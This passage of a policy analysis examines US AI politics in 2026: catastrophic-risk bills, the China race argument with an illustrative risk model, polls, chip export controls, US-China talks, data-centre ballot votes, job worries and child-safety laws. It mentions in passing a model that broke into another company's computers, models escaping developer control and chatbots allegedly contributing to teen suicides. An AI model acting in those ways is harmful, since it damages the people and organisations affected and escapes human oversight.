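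Democrats now have the power to bring their own bills to a vote. Trahan wants to begin with what she calls the "emerging bipartisan consensus on catastrophic risk", and is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to match. The new version would place independent evaluators inside the largest AI companies and require the companies to report near misses. It would also let the government pause a model whose developer had failed to reduce catastrophic risks. Such a law would easily pass the policy test. But it would need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto, so its supporters still need Republicans.

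## Has rivalry with China changed the argument over AI safety?

Opponents of laws on advanced AI often argue that slowing down American companies would let China overtake them. The debate then shifts from how dangerous a system is to who builds it first, and people who want limits start to look like they are helping a rival country.

In June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described China getting ahead as America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026). In September, he added that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter". President Trump has aimed similar warnings mostly at people who want to restrict data centres or slow AI down (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

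In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on a panel in Washington with two Chinese scientists and called for more international cooperation on AI regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Doug Kelly, who heads the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, said that lawmakers who called for more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. Bessent gave "AI safety" a new meaning when he wrote that the real threat to it was letting any other nation set the global standard.

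Appeals to the rivalry can work as what Schattschneider called a flank attack. A campaigner who brings up China only has to persuade people that losing to China would be worse than the technology's risks, not that the technology is safe.

### Can caution make a catastrophe more likely?

The rivalry is not just a distraction from AI catastrophe, because a Chinese system could cause one too. Suppose that everything depends on the first very powerful system. If American developers hurry, they will certainly build it first, with a 10% chance of catastrophe. If they are careful, their own system has only a 2% chance of causing one, but a Chinese developer may finish first. Let *q* be the probability of that, and *c* the chance that the Chinese system causes a catastrophe. The total risk if the Americans are careful is:

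2% × (1 − *q*) + *c* × *q*

| Risk from the Chinese system (*c*) | Chance that China is first (*q*) | Total risk if Americans are careful | Total risk if Americans hurry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 6% | 10% |
| 20% | 50% | 11% | 10% |
| 20% | 20% | 5.6% | 10% |

These numbers are invented, but they show what the race argument depends on. American caution raises the total risk only if the Chinese developer is more dangerous than a hurried American one and also has a good chance of finishing first. With *c* at 20%, that chance has to be above 44%. The model also treats China's behaviour as fixed, although Chinese developers might hurry more if they saw Americans hurrying.

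Many people who want to win the AI race worry that an authoritarian government with the best AI could dominate other countries. That is a reason to hurry even if hurrying makes a catastrophe more likely. But the two dangers are different, and calling both "risk" makes the change of subject easy to miss. The investor Marc Andreessen did this in an essay against AI safety regulation, which called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI".

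### Who brought the race to Washington?

American officials began to worry about losing to China in 2017, when the Chinese government set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. Technology companies soon began using that worry to their advantage. In 2018, testifying after a scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave the United States behind its Chinese competitors.

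Sam Altman of OpenAI had gone further the year before. He told US intelligence officials that China had started a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most mental work, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. Transformer, citing the *New Yorker*, reports that one official later concluded this was a sales pitch.

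But some of the people who turned rivalry with China into policy came from the circle worried about AI catastrophe. Jason Matheny had researched threats to human survival at Oxford, then worked at the National Security Commission on AI, which warned in 2021 that the United States was not prepared for China's progress. He was also one of several officials whose work led to the Biden administration's broad controls on chip exports in October 2022. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which funded early work on AI catastrophe, also funded two research organisations that influenced the administration's thinking. It is also the main funder of Transformer, as the article discloses. In 2024 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that allied countries develop AI quickly while keeping advanced chips from their rivals.

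The race argument came from people worried about AI safety as well as from outsiders indifferent to it. Many of those worried about safety were concerned about both what AGI might do and who would control it, which is natural if AGI is close and extremely powerful.

The Trump administration still described AI as a race with China but dropped much of this reasoning. One of its AI advisers, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction. David Sacks, then the White House's senior official on AI, said that winning meant the world running on American technology instead of China's. The administration opened its AI Action Plan of July 2025 by declaring that the country was "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". It then proposed to remove regulatory barriers, speed up the building of AI infrastructure and discourage state AI laws. Officials have much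 less reason to think about loss of control in a race for market share than in a race to AGI.

### How opponents of regulation used the race

In 2024 California legislators considered SB 1047, a bill requiring companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Newsom vetoed it, but opponents had raised many other objections, so it is hard to tell how much the warning about China influenced his decision. The American Edge Project later ran advertisements about the AI race with China, and Kelly argued that a patchwork of state laws would give China an opportunity.

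Companies also cited the race with China in requests that had little to do with safety or defence. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Action Plan and cited it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright restrictions on training data. Samm Sacks, who studies China at the think tank New America, described the general tactic to Transformer: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

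Legislators have repeated the argument. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses often described AI as a hostile competition between countries. The witnesses linked light regulation to American values, and a number of senators then did the same. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a statement from a later hearing, titled "Winning the AI Race", about the need to outrace China "in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The senators may have held these views before any company spoke to them, so the hearings are weak evidence that lobbying changed their minds.

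The argument from rivalry with China has also often failed. The Senate dropped the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, and New York adopted the RAISE Act.

### Is China racing?

People who take the rivalry seriously have good reasons. AI can help a country develop weapons and break into computer networks, and Bessent says attackers are already using Chinese models. Amodei has warned that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it builds powerful AI first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which opposes a race, reports that Altman and Amodei think a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a government programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to develop AGI first.

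The main critic of this view, the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, argues that the story of China racing to superintelligence is largely an American invention. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his claim that the existing race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

Chinese policy documents give this some support. The government's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, concentrates on spreading AI through existing industries and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The latest five-year plan, published in March 2026, contains only a cautious line about exploring ways to develop general AI. Chinese companies have also had much less money than American ones. Zhipu AI, one of the best known, raised about $2 billion through its funding rounds and stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI.

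However, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and a published plan is a poor guide to what a government might do in secret or decide next year. Ó hÉigeartaigh also worked with Transformer's writer on the research behind its history, so that article and his papers are not independent of each other. China could also gain a military advantage from AI without seeking AGI. The evidence that the two countries are rivals is much stronger than the evidence that China is rushing to build AGI.

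American talk of a race with China might help start one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that China may feel compelled to race if the idea becomes widely accepted. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, one Chinese participant complained that the Action Plan's opening line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. In the model above, this would raise both *q* and *c*, because Chinese developers would work faster and take less care.

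### Does the public want to win?

Many Americans want their country to lead in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 37% of 2,000 adults surveyed that spring rated the importance of American leadership 10 out of 10, and 38% gave the same rating to their concern about China leading. In June 2026, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43% thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead. That view was more common among Republicans (54%) than Democrats (34%), and among people aged 65 and over (56%) than those under 30 (26%).

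In Change Research's April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters, a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if that might mean giving up the lead to China. Swartz (2026) reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that more Republicans supported regulation than opposed it, even with that tradeoff. Change Research found a similar preference in March 2025, but most voters in that survey also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down.

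These results are compatible. Suppose that, of 100 voters, 50 want both strict rules and an American lead, 30 want only the rules, 15 want only the lead and 5 want neither. A poll about the lead would find 65 in favour, and a poll about the rules would find 80. If a third poll asks voters to choose between them, and the 50 who want both split 30 to 20 in favour of rules, then rules win by 60 to 35. A politician could quote the first poll and a safety campaigner could quote the third, although no voter has changed their mind.

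The wording of the choice also affects poll results. In a June 2024 poll reported by TIME, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a careful approach to AI over moving as fast as possible to be first. But respondents were told that the careful approach would keep dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so they could have chosen it because they feared other countries. The sponsor, the AI Policy Institute, campaigns for slower development. A March 2026 poll also found AI guardrails more popular than leading China (Jones, 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*), but its sponsor, a coalition of artists and other creative workers, wants limits on AI.

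These polls also don't show whether the desire to lead is growing. RAND's 37% and Pew's 43% aren't directly comparable, because RAND used a scale from 0 to 10 and Pew used verbal categories. The apparent rise of 6 points depends on which RAND scores are equivalent to Pew's "extremely or very important". If 9 and 10 are, RAND's figure becomes about 45% and the rise becomes a slight fall. If 8 is included too, RAND's figure is about 56% and the fall is 13 points. Change Research asked yet another question, and only of registered voters.

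People who agree about AI safety can still disagree about whether to work with other countries. In a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in May 2026, 80% put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation, including 77% of Republicans. But 51% wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI and 49% wanted it to act independently, a tie given the 3-point margin of error. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that about six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, while about six in ten Republicans favoured acting alone. A campaigner who wants support from both parties might do better to talk about testing models than about treaties.

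In Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment, people on average preferred international rules to national ones. Support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States, so the Chinese and American publics may want similar things. However, the experiment did not test how people respond to a warning about losing to a rival.

### Experiments on the China argument

The best way to measure the effect of the race argument is to show it to a randomly chosen group of people. Zhang and Dafoe (2019) did this in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, before most people had used a chatbot. One group read that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China. Another read a warning, quoting Elon Musk, that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. A third read a similar warning that quoted Stephen Hawking and appealed to the good of all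 humanity, and a control group read no article.

All the participants then said how much they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this risked worsening an arms race. They also said how much they agreed that the United States should cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

Only the Musk article had a clear effect, lowering agreement with military investment by 27%. The article about staying ahead of China barely changed opinions. On average, people weakly agreed with both statements, and agreeing with one had almost no relationship to disagreeing with the other (a correlation of −0.05).

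This is mildly reassuring for people who want limits, but the experiment probably understates the power of the race argument. Everyone in it, including the control group, had first read that analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning, so the experiment measured only the effect of an extra article. The questions were also about weapons, not safety rules for AI companies.

Researchers could run a current version of the experiment by describing a bill like the FRONTIER Act to everyone and telling a random half that it might let China catch up. If the warning lowered support for the bill without changing people's estimate of the danger from AI, that would be good evidence of displacement as Schattschneider described it. The RAND survey gives one reason to expect an effect. People who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about Chinese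 leadership, which suggests that this worry comes from how people feel about China. A warning about China could therefore persuade someone who knows nothing about the bill.

### Chip controls

The rivalry has also given the US government a reason to restrict AI. Developers need large numbers of advanced chips to train the most powerful models, and American companies design most of the best chips. Since October 2022 the government has limited which chips companies may sell to China.

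Both sides of the dispute over export controls on AI chips say they want to beat China. Anthropic wants tighter controls so that China can't build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which makes the chips, has called the controls "misguided" and argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. David Sacks similarly argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to make its own. A politician who wants to beat China could therefore support either more restrictions or fewer.

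The Trump administration has wavered between these positions. It lets China buy Nvidia's second-tier chip, the H200, under licence. But in November 2026, amid a scandal at Nvidia over alleged Chinese spying, the Commerce Department tightened the rules. Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centres abroad, a loophole described in McQue's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). Data centres that use advanced American chips now need a licence to provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. Exporters also need licences to send such chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, though many American-owned customers are exempt, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

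Although these controls don't make American systems safer, they may make it easier to slow down at home because they reduce the chance that a Chinese developer finishes first. In the model, lowering *q* from 50% to 20% cuts the total risk of American caution from 11% to 5.6%, making caution safer than hurrying. Amodei can therefore support chip controls and ask American companies to slow down together without contradicting himself. But companies can also use a longer lead to build more powerful systems, and the export rules don't stop them.

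The controls might also work less well over time. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to develop its own chips, although he thought it was probably many years behind.

### Talks between rivals

Governments can negotiate about a danger while competing over it, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited missile defences in 1972. Trump and President Xi Jinping of China met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. They expect to meet again in Miami in December, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

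US and Chinese officials held the first dialogue on AI in September as part of trade negotiations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. At the end of Xi's visit to Washington that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Their announcements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes, were nearly identical. Less than three weeks earlier, Bessent had said that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead.

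In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The danger AI researchers had warned about was now on the agenda of a meeting between the two presidents. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

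The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November produced an understanding on military AI. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, and that competition between the countries would not affect this. In the same interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he argued that American companies had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

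The leaders' own statements were further apart. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. Trump said AI had harmful elements that needed careful management, but he opposed global regulation that might stifle it. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting described no specific safety mechanism.

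The practical results are small so far. An incident channel could save time if a model escaped its developer's control and spread across borders. But by mid-November neither government had publicly said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how the military understanding will work. Unlike the 1972 treaty, the 2026 agreements do not limit what either country may build.

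The talks may matter more in American politics. Conservatives attacked Sanders for discussing AI regulation alongside two Chinese scientists. Later the same year, a Republican administration was arranging with the Chinese government to compare safety tests. This makes it harder for Republicans to treat such cooperation as disloyal.

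## Are jobs and data centres becoming the main conflict over AI?

Data centres have become the main local conflict over AI in the United States, and jobs could become the main national one. Both issues set residents, workers and critics of corporate power against AI companies and their investors, and both can put Democrats and Republicans on the same side. People drawn into the debate by these issues might help those who worry about an AI catastrophe, because nobody can train a powerful model without a data centre. But they might also accept a settlement, such as cheaper electricity or a tax on AI profits, that does nothing to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

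### What voters decided about data centres

AI companies use data centres, which are buildings full of computers, to train models and run them for customers. On 3 November 2026, voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in ten states. The table groups these 40 results, which come from *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026).

| What voters did | Measures |
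|---|---|
| Approved a full ban | 5 |
| Approved a partial ban, such as one on large data centres only | 12 |
| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Approved zoning rules, financial guarantees or a requirement for voters' consent | 5 |
| Approved a non-binding statement of opposition | 2 |
| Rejected rezoning or another step that would have helped a project | 6 |
| Rejected a non-binding statement of support | 7 |

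The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement to review certain developments, including data centres. Voters had also favoured limits in all six local measures before November.

These results probably overstate national opposition. Such questions tend to reach the ballot where a company wants to build or opponents have already organised, and about half of the 41 measures were in Ohio. Nine of the 40 results were not legally binding. Still, the industry lost in both Kansas and California, which usually vote for different parties.

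By August 2026, New York had become the first state to impose a moratorium on data centres. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) attributes it to Governor Kathy Hochul, a centrist Democrat, and Kristen Gonzalez, a progressive state senator, whose general approaches to AI differed.

### Why they objected

Voters' reasons were mostly local. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, land use and local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution, which Black environmental organisers had been fighting for years. Water was also a concern. In Grove City, Ohio, developers now need voters' approval for any project that uses more than 50 acres of land, 20 megawatts of power or 500,000 gallons of water a day.

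None of the limits Bonatesta describes depends on what the computers are for. Grove City applies the same rule to a data centre that trains the world's most powerful model as to one that stores family photographs, if both use the same amount of power.

Opinion was still unsettled a year before the vote. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) reports a December 2025 poll of registered voters for Navigator Research, a project advised by progressive strategists. In the poll, 36% said they would support a data centre in their community, 32% would oppose one and 32% were unsure. Republicans supported one by a margin of 15 points, while Democrats opposed one by 5. Voters in both parties worried most about higher utility bills. In March 2026, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier saw a political divide over AI in general but few leaders with a firm position on it (*As the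 US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*).

Separate national polls can't show how many opponents of data centres also fear a catastrophe. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% of adults were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. If that figure and Navigator's 32% described the same 100 people, anywhere from 5 to all 32 of the opponents of data centres would share that concern.

A better poll would ask the same people both questions, then ask the opponents whether they would still object if the company paid for its own power plant and cut their electricity bills. The AI safety movement would have allies in those who still objected because they feared the models, while those who dropped their objection would be allies only until the company made a good enough offer.

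### Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon

On 15 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a nationalist and former chief strategist to President Trump, both took part in a Washington conference on the dangers of AI. According to Janssen (2026), in *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*, the host was the Future of Life Institute. The institute, which was behind the 2023 pause letter, was now trying to unite the left and right wings of the backlash against AI companies.

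Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, won loud applause there for proposing to ban systems "too powerful for humans to control." He and Sanders also attacked the industry's campaign spending, and Sanders gave his usual speech against oligarchy. Janssen saw a strong desire to confront the companies but no clear way to turn it into action.

The conference shows that Sanders and Bannon have a common opponent, but it is weak evidence of a political alliance because neither had to give anything up to attend. In an alliance in Schattschneider's sense, their followers would have to put AI ahead of the conflict between the parties, for example by voting for a candidate from the other party. Republicans in Congress could also show that they put AI first by voting for one of Sanders's bills.

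The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* names three Republicans, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah, among critics who worry about the power of a tiny elite and the effects of AI on families and communities. These Republicans are fairly willing to restrict data centres, but their proposals on labour are vaguer because the subject raises uncomfortable questions for their party.

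Leicht argues in *AI & Jobs* that turning against AI would break the alliance between Trump's populist supporters and technology investors on which Republicans depend. Democrats can accuse Republicans of selling out workers to big technology companies, which fits what Democratic populists have been saying for years. If Leicht is right, data centres may remain an issue that cuts across party lines, while jobs become another subject on which the parties disagree.

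Opinions of AI also seem to divide by class. In the Navigator poll, college graduates, white-collar workers and people in households earning more than $100,000 a year viewed AI more favourably than other people did. But most people who liked AI also wanted more regulation, so class is a poor guide to who supports regulation.

### How much do jobs matter?

Americans worry about jobs and about losing control of AI to a similar degree. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults attached great importance to preventing either, and both goals ranked above protecting the environment and growing the economy. The poll did not make people choose between the two. One respondent, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that job losses were his main concern and that he could picture self-driving trucks on the motorway day and night.

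The employment evidence only partly supports the fear of job losses from AI. Hiring of young people has weakened in some occupations exposed to AI, but researchers disagree about the cause and have not found a broad loss of jobs. People mostly fear what more capable systems will do. Large, visible layoffs would probably make jobs a much more intense political issue.

Democrats have proposed more ambitious remedies as concern has grown. In September 2025 they were discussing taxes, a trust fund and retraining, according to Axios' *Inside Democrats' emerging AI playbook* (2025). The following May, Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed taxing AI companies and data centres, according to Axios' *Inside the Democratic resistance on AI* (2026). In October Senator Ruben Gallego called for a public jobs programme modelled on the New Deal, one of several plans that Hashim and Irwin describe in *Democrats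 prepare to battle over AI regulation* (2026).

Some activists want to change who controls AI as well as who bears its effects. *At Netroots Nation, Progressives Divided on AI* (Jackson, 2026) recounts a debate among organisers in Atlanta where some argued for a "people's AI" outside Silicon Valley's control. Others on the left are more hostile to AI itself.

Workers also disagree about data centres. At the convention of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, leaders called on politicians to impose significant regulation on AI. Yet Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) notes that unions see work for their members in building data centres. An electrician may earn a good living building a data centre whose models later replace a clerk in the same federation. High-paying union jobs were among the benefits of data centres that appealed most to voters in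 the Navigator poll, so a company that promises to hire union labour may be able to divide its opponents.

### What do Democrats think the fight is about?

Democrats disagree about whether AI policy should mainly prevent a catastrophe, protect workers and residents, or take power away from a few companies. Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (January 2026) described a choice between a populist message and one friendlier to innovation. Advocacy groups had attacked Hakeem Jeffries, the party's House leader, because the heads of his new AI commission had close ties to big technology companies.

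Winning Congress made the Democrats' disagreement over AI more consequential but did not resolve it. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) expects the party to break into several camps. It quotes one insider as saying that there was no plan, only "various tribes warring in the dark." The table simplifies the paper's description of these camps.

| Democrats | Data centres and jobs | Advanced AI |
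|---|---|---|
| Progressives | Moratoriums, and taxes to protect workers | Ban superintelligence |
| Business-friendly members | Agreements that give communities a share of the benefits | Slow development without banning it |
| Incrementalists | | Apply existing state disclosure rules nationally |
| Allies of AI safety groups | | Independent audits and limits on chip exports |

The progressives who care most about jobs and data centres have also made the strongest demand about dangerous systems. Casar and Sara Jacobs of California proposed a tax plan to protect workers in August 2026. Casar and Sanders then introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Jacobs worked with Don Beyer of Virginia on a bill for a federal AI agency and an emergency switch to shut down models. Sanders has called for a data-centre moratorium together with worker protection and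 safety talks with China. These combined positions are an example of conflict extension, at least among the legislators most committed to the issue.

Alex Bores used the newer issues of jobs, children and the environment to defend a law about the older issue of losing control of AI. The industry attacked him for co-writing the law, New York's RAISE Act. In Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, he responds that the industry fears him as an obstacle to its "unbridled control over the American worker, over our kids, over the environment." His response offered voters a reason to support him even if they had never thought about losing control of AI.

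Campaign groups on the left find it harder to work together. According to Gage, the main disagreement is that AI safety groups think the technology could be catastrophic, while the AI Populists think the problem is who controls it. Catherine Bracy, a progressive, complains that the AI safety groups are better funded and save their harshest criticism for the left. But in *The Critics are Right*, she also says that progressives talk too much about economic structure to inspire ordinary people. Critics of the AI safety groups also distrust their funding. In *Democrats Are Playing With the AI Fire*, Gallagher (2026) argues that it is dangerous to let AI companies help fund safety initiatives when they want to shape regulation in their own favour.

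The two diagnoses sometimes lead to the same policy. If companies take risks because they profit from being first, weakening their political influence, making them liable for harm and forcing them to accept independent audits would help under either diagnosis. But a publicly owned system could also escape human control, and a government worried about China might hurry as much as a private company. Giving every citizen a share of the profits would address the complaint about ownership without solving the technical problem.

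Centrists have other objections. According to Saunders' *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It*, a report for the Chamber of Progress, a centre-left group linked to the technology industry, contends that Democrats' hostility to the industry lost them the working-class voters it was meant to attract. Axios' *Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative* (2026) reports that former Obama and Biden officials have started the American Innovation Policy Forum, which plans to hold meetings around the country to hear people's concerns about AI. These meetings will probably produce many complaints about electricity bills, while people who fear a catastrophe are less likely to think a local meeting can address it.

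Presidential hopefuls have been cautious about the more extreme danger of uncontrollable AI. When Axios asked nearly 20 Democrats whether they supported Sanders's call for AI companies to "stop building machines that humans cannot control", only one answered directly (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, 2026). More than half of voters in a poll reported by Mousicos (*Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, 2026) opposed letting companies build superintelligence, so the politicians' caution doesn't follow from public opinion. They may expect these voters to care more about other things, or may worry about what a ban would cost.

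Pressure from organised groups could change this. Gold (2026) reports in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* that Guardrails Action threatened candidates in October with "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulations. This suggests that groups on the populist side have begun to treat safety as part of their cause.

### Would a moratorium slow dangerous AI?

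A moratorium reduces the risk of catastrophe only if it slows or changes the training of powerful models. Suppose a company plans to have 100 units of computing power next year, 30 for training and 70 for its customers. A town then objects to a data centre that would supply 20 of those units.

| What happens next | Are the town's residents satisfied? | Computing power for training |
|---|---|---|
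| The company cancels the site and cuts all its computing equally | Yes | 24 |
| It cancels the site and cuts only what its customers use | Yes | 30 |
| It builds the same data centre in another state | Yes | 30, perhaps later |
| It stays, pays for its own power and compensates residents | Probably | 30 |

The residents can get what they want in all four cases, but training shrinks in only one of them. A company racing to build the best model has a strong reason to protect training and cut something else. It can also put training almost anywhere with enough electricity, because a model in training doesn't need to be near its users.

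Companies find it harder to move a planned data centre elsewhere as more places refuse. Hashim and Irwin's newsletter links to an article by Kirsten Horton on how AI could outgrow the American power grid. If suitable sites are already scarce, each refusal matters more. A national moratorium would have a much larger effect than a local one, although American companies could still build abroad. Even a delay would be useful if researchers used the time to make models safer.

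Technology shares fell sharply after the election because investors feared that Democratic victories would slow the construction of data centres, according to Irwin and colleagues. But share prices reflect expected profits, and investors would lose money from a slowdown whether it affected training or only services for customers.

The best evidence that residents would accept a settlement comes from the Navigator poll, which asked voters about two replies to the argument that the country should build more data centres to create jobs and compete with China. The first reply was to build them in a way that protected consumers and the environment and made technology companies pay their fair share. Its supporters outnumbered its opponents by 44 points. The second reply was to slow or stop construction, which was ahead by only 4 points.

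The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the second reply included a longer list of accusations, such as harming people's health and making billionaires even richer. The poll also came before many voters had heard much about data centres. When towns voted in November, 17 of the 27 measures they approved were full or partial bans. But the ballot gave most voters no chance to choose a data centre with lower electricity bills.

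Business-friendly Democrats already favour this kind of settlement, through community benefit agreements. If these agreements spread, people worried about AI catastrophe might lose support from opponents of data centres. They would then be worse off than the scientists who opposed missile defence, since moving the missiles away from the suburbs at least made a heavy defence of cities less likely.

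The local victories have also had effects beyond building permits. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, after the votes, Senator Ed Markey said technology executives would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas". Irwin and colleagues expect aggressive investigations into how AI companies responded to recent hacking incidents. A committee that questions an executive about electricity bills can also ask about a model that broke into another company's computers. Irwin and colleagues also think that Congress could seriously consider bans on both new data centres and superintelligence.

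### What would a deal on jobs change?

No major deal on jobs has passed, and the effect of one on dangerous AI would depend on its design. Gallego's public jobs programme would help people who had lost their jobs to AI, but would not affect how companies build AI. A rule that made it expensive to replace workers with AI would make more capable systems less profitable, which might slow their development.

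A tax on AI companies could either slow AI development or give the government a reason to support it. Suppose that AI companies make $100 billion a year by automating work and the government takes $20 billion of it to support the workers who lose their jobs. The companies keep $80 billion and still have a powerful reason to build better models. The government has a reason to let them, because if it slowed AI down, it would have to replace the $20 billion. A higher tax would weaken the companies' incentive but make the government more dependent on the revenue.

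Legislators who worry about catastrophe could instead make safety a condition of the bargain. A state with a moratorium could offer to lift it for companies that accept independent audits of the models they train, and Congress could attach the same condition to a jobs programme. A town council would struggle to negotiate how to test a frontier model, but New York's legislature has already passed a law on the subject.

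## Do child-safety laws crowd out or carry rules on catastrophic risk?

Concern for children helped defeat a proposed ban on state AI laws in 2025, which left states free to write rules on catastrophic risk as well. Since then, the White House has attacked other state AI laws but promised to spare those on child safety, and it has offered Congress new protections for children in exchange for a similar ban. The evidence that child safety has crowded out rules on catastrophic risk is weak so far, but these bargains could still have that effect.

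### Named victims and parents who testify

In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, alleging that one of its chatbots had contributed to the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI over his death. Garcia and Adam's father, Matthew Raine, testified to a Senate subcommittee the following month. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) describes another mother, Cynthia Montoya of Colorado, whose daughter Juliana started using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year.

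Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired the hearing, then joined Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, in proposing the GUARD Act. It would make companies verify users' ages and keep minors away from companion chatbots, which are designed to keep up a relationship with the user. According to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026), the Senate Judiciary Committee voted unanimously to advance the bill.

Garcia can tell senators what happened to a particular child, while a witness who warns about extinction has to describe something nobody has seen. Psychologists have long argued that people respond more to one identified victim than to many anonymous ones, although the average effect in experiments is small. Parents can also watch their own children use chatbots, so they rely less on cues from their political party.

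Neither party can campaign against protecting children, but politicians can oppose a particular bill. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) recounts that Governor Newsom vetoed the LEAD for Kids Act in 2025 and that its backers then turned it into a proposed ballot measure. Technology companies seldom attack the aim of these bills. But few voters will notice an exemption in a definition, and McQue reports that the companies have tried to write state chatbot rules in ways that exempt some of their key products.

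### How the Senate came to vote 99 to 1

In spring 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into Trump's tax and spending bill. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas wrote a Senate version that used federal broadband money to make states comply. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, lists legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents.

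Another opponent was Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee who co-sponsored the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill mainly about social media. On the last weekend of June, she and Cruz agreed to shorten the ban to five years. Their version would have let states keep rules on subjects such as child online safety and artists' voices if the rules did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, according to The Star's *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025).

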